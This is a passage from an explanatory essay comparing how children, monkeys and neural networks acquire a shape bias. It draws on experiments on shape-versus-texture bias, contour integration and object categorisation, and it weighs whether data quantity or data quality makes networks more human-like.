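If the classifier instead trains first on images with no texture, it learns $w = (1, 0)$. When the texture is then restored to strength 2, every ordinary photograph already has the correct total, so there is no error and the weights don't change. A cat in elephant skin now scores $+1$. The final training photographs are the same as before, but the classifier uses only shape because it trained on the textureless images first.

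The same mechanism may explain why a developmental diet has a lasting effect, but not why shuffling the diet weakened the shape bias. In the example, training on a shuffled mixture of images with and without texture would also lead to $(1, 0)$, the only weights that give every image the right total. The advantage of a developmental order must come from something the example leaves out, such as nonlinear features or limited training time.

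### How children and small networks learn to go by shape

Experimenters have taught the shape bias to young children. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) describes a 2002 experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues with 17-month-old children. In weekly play sessions over seven weeks, the children learned four made-up names, such as "wif". Objects with the same name had the same shape but very different colours and materials. Unlike children who had not attended the sessions, these children then extended other new names to objects of the same shape, even objects they had never seen.

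Feinman and Lake gave small networks similar training. In the simplest version, each object was a list of 60 binary numbers, with 20 each for shape, colour and texture. Objects with the same name had the same shape, while their colours and textures varied at random. They then showed the network a new object and three others, each of which matched it in just one respect, and recorded which of the three had network features most similar to the new object's.

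An untrained network chose the shape match 35% of the time, which is about chance level. After learning three examples of each of four categories, it did so 80% of the time, although every shape, colour and texture in the test was new. A convolutional network trained on pictures reached 75% after six examples of each of eight categories. A network can therefore learn a shape bias without a dataset the size of ImageNet if the names follow shape closely enough.

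As a control, the researchers named the objects by colour instead. The convolutional network then developed a colour bias from only three examples in each of two categories. The architecture made colour easier to learn, presumably because a single pixel can reveal it, but the names determined which bias the network acquired. In the two-cue example, randomly varying texture would add error to the total, so the best weights would again be $(1, 0)$.

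Feinman and Lake also compared the timing with that of children. In a 2004 study of eight toddlers, those whose attention to shape grew most also learned the most names for countable things, with a correlation of 0.81. Across 20 networks, the equivalent correlation was 0.76. Neither correlation shows that the bias speeds up word learning, since faster learners might improve at both. The 2002 lessons are better evidence about the cause of the bias, because the experimenters controlled which children received them.

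Unlike the names a toddler learns, many of ImageNet's labels distinguish breeds of dog, which often have similar outlines but different coats. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith considered these labels as a possible source of the preference for texture. The labels can't be the only source, because most networks that learned their features without labels also favoured texture. But those networks' final classifiers still used ImageNet's labels, so the experiment did not completely remove their influence.

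The answer also depends on which cue competes with shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested shape against colour and reported a shape bias in networks trained on ImageNet. Feinman and Lake give the score as 0.68. The finding of a texture bias, published a year later, is compatible with this result because a network can prefer shape to colour and texture to shape.

### Do larger datasets teach networks to join up contours?

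*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of how people and networks compare on fragmented pictures, which test contour integration. The fragments were either short lines along the object's contour or dots that gave no direction, and observers chose from 12 categories. With only 35% of the possible fragments, people were still right about half the time, while most networks were barely better than chance.

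A network's accuracy correlated strongly with the size of its training set (0.81) and less with the amount of computation it used per image (0.33). Architecture mattered less than either. These figures are for networks whose final classifier was trained on 120 extra fragmented images. Networks trained on more images also tended to gain more from lines than from dots, as people do. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn contour integration from data, without the special connections between neighbouring neurons that researchers have traditionally thought responsible for it in the brain.

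The correlation doesn't isolate the effect of data, because networks trained on billions of images are often newer and larger, and many learned from captions. The researchers trained 514 of the 1,038 networks themselves, which helps mostly at the smaller end of the range.

The best networks were also trained on far more images than a child sees. A person who is awake for 12 hours a day and moves their eyes three times a second takes about 240 million glances by the age of five. Five billion images is roughly 20 times as many, and a child's glances keep returning to the same few rooms. If networks acquire the ability from the quantity of images, children probably acquire it in some other way.

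Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet with fragmented pictures added. The network learned to recognise more fragmented objects and scored higher on the cue-conflict images than a network trained on stylised pictures, but it became slightly worse at recognising full-colour images. A modest number of suitable images can therefore produce a bias that otherwise seems to require a very large dataset.

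The 2025 paper described GPT-4o as nearly as good as people, but a year later the same group, Herzog and colleagues, reported that all the networks fell far below people on fragmented images. They also reported that the networks' ability to integrate contours seemed unrelated to how well they recognised objects in general. The two papers don't directly conflict over training data, because dataset size and recognition ability are different measures. But if networks can recognise ordinary objects without integrating contours, improving their recognition won't necessarily teach them to integrate contours.

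### What monkeys and image-only networks miss

Monkeys are a useful comparison because they share much of the human visual system but have no language. As with the cat in elephant skin, only a new case shows which rule an animal has learned. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a penguin. Because a penguin is a bird that swims, how an animal classifies it shows whether the animal learned "bird or fish" or "flies or swims".

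In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three monkeys to drag a picture into one of two boxes, rewarding correct choices with juice. The monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things in four to six days, reaching about 90% accuracy. They also learned to distinguish natural from artificial objects and mammals from other animals, and applied these rules to kinds of object that had not appeared in training.

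The monkeys did badly with rules that depend on human knowledge. On new pictures of things related to fire or water, such as lighters and bathtubs, they were right 46% to 64% of the time. With objects from Western or Eastern culture, such as Easter eggs and mooncakes, they did no better than chance. Networks trained only on images scored 53% to 75% on the first task and 46% to 60% on the second. CLIP, which learned from images and captions, was above chance on both, and people were almost perfect. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' pattern of success was closest to that of image-only networks, while the human pattern was closest to that of networks trained with text.

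The result is suggestive, but the comparison does not isolate language. CLIP's training set was hundreds of times larger than ImageNet and probably contained many more mooncakes. A fair test would train the same network on the same pictures with and without captions. The monkeys had presumably never encountered an Easter egg or seen what people do with one, so they lacked experience with such objects as well as words for them.

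A mooncake's appearance doesn't show where people eat it, so the failure also concerns knowledge more than visual bias. On a more visual test, the monkeys sorted cartoons, silhouettes and close-ups of animals without visible legs into animate and inanimate, and were right 73% to 88% of the time. Using an outline evidently doesn't require language, even if learning names teaches children to apply them to other objects with a similar shape.

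### Enough data, or the right kind?

One view is that human-like biases will emerge from enough data. Lonnqvist and colleagues argue that their results challenge the need to build such biases in by hand. If so, networks trained on more images should become more human-like whatever their architecture, without help from human judgements. The results on contours and CLIP's relatively human pattern of mistakes both fit this prediction.

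Other results count against this view. As networks became more accurate, they relied less on the parts of an image that people find important, and the amount of training data didn't explain which networks stayed closer to biological vision. Large pretrained networks' judgments of broad similarity also differed widely from people's until AligNet brought them together. A defender could reply that these networks still had too little data, but the view can't be tested unless they specify how much would be enough.

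The same paper by Lonnqvist and colleagues suggests an alternative explanation, that training images may differ too much from what people see. For example, photographers choose clear views, so online pictures contain fewer partly hidden objects than everyday life does. If human-like experience is what networks lack, changing the images should change a network's biases even when the number of images stays the same. The altered crops and colours changed biases in this way, and so did the developmental diet, with only 1.5 million photographs.

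But random colour distortion and event-camera recordings also increased shape bias, though they are unlike anything a child sees, whereas networks trained on video from a real child's head camera still favoured texture. Shape bias may depend on whether the images make texture an unreliable guide, and human development may be just one of several ways to make it unreliable.

If networks need human judgements, they should fall short without them wherever a category depends on what people know or care about. The difficulty with Western and Eastern objects fits this view, as does the improvement from AligNet on broad similarity. The claim is much weaker for shape bias, because cropping, noise and distillation all increased it without any human responses.

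A brain-like architecture does not seem to be enough for a network to acquire human preferences from ordinary training. CORnet, which was built to resemble the brain, did not acquire them, at least for texture, and architecture had only a weak effect on contour integration. Architecture can still matter, however. On shifted digits, a convolutional network generalised across positions in a way that an MLP did not, even with a good teacher.

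None of these experiments directly compares the effects of data quantity and data quality. Researchers could do so by training one architecture on several amounts of ordinary photographs and on the same amounts of child-like video, then comparing how quickly each kind of data makes the network more like people. They would have to use the same unaltered test images throughout, or a change in the input could again be mistaken for a change in the learner.
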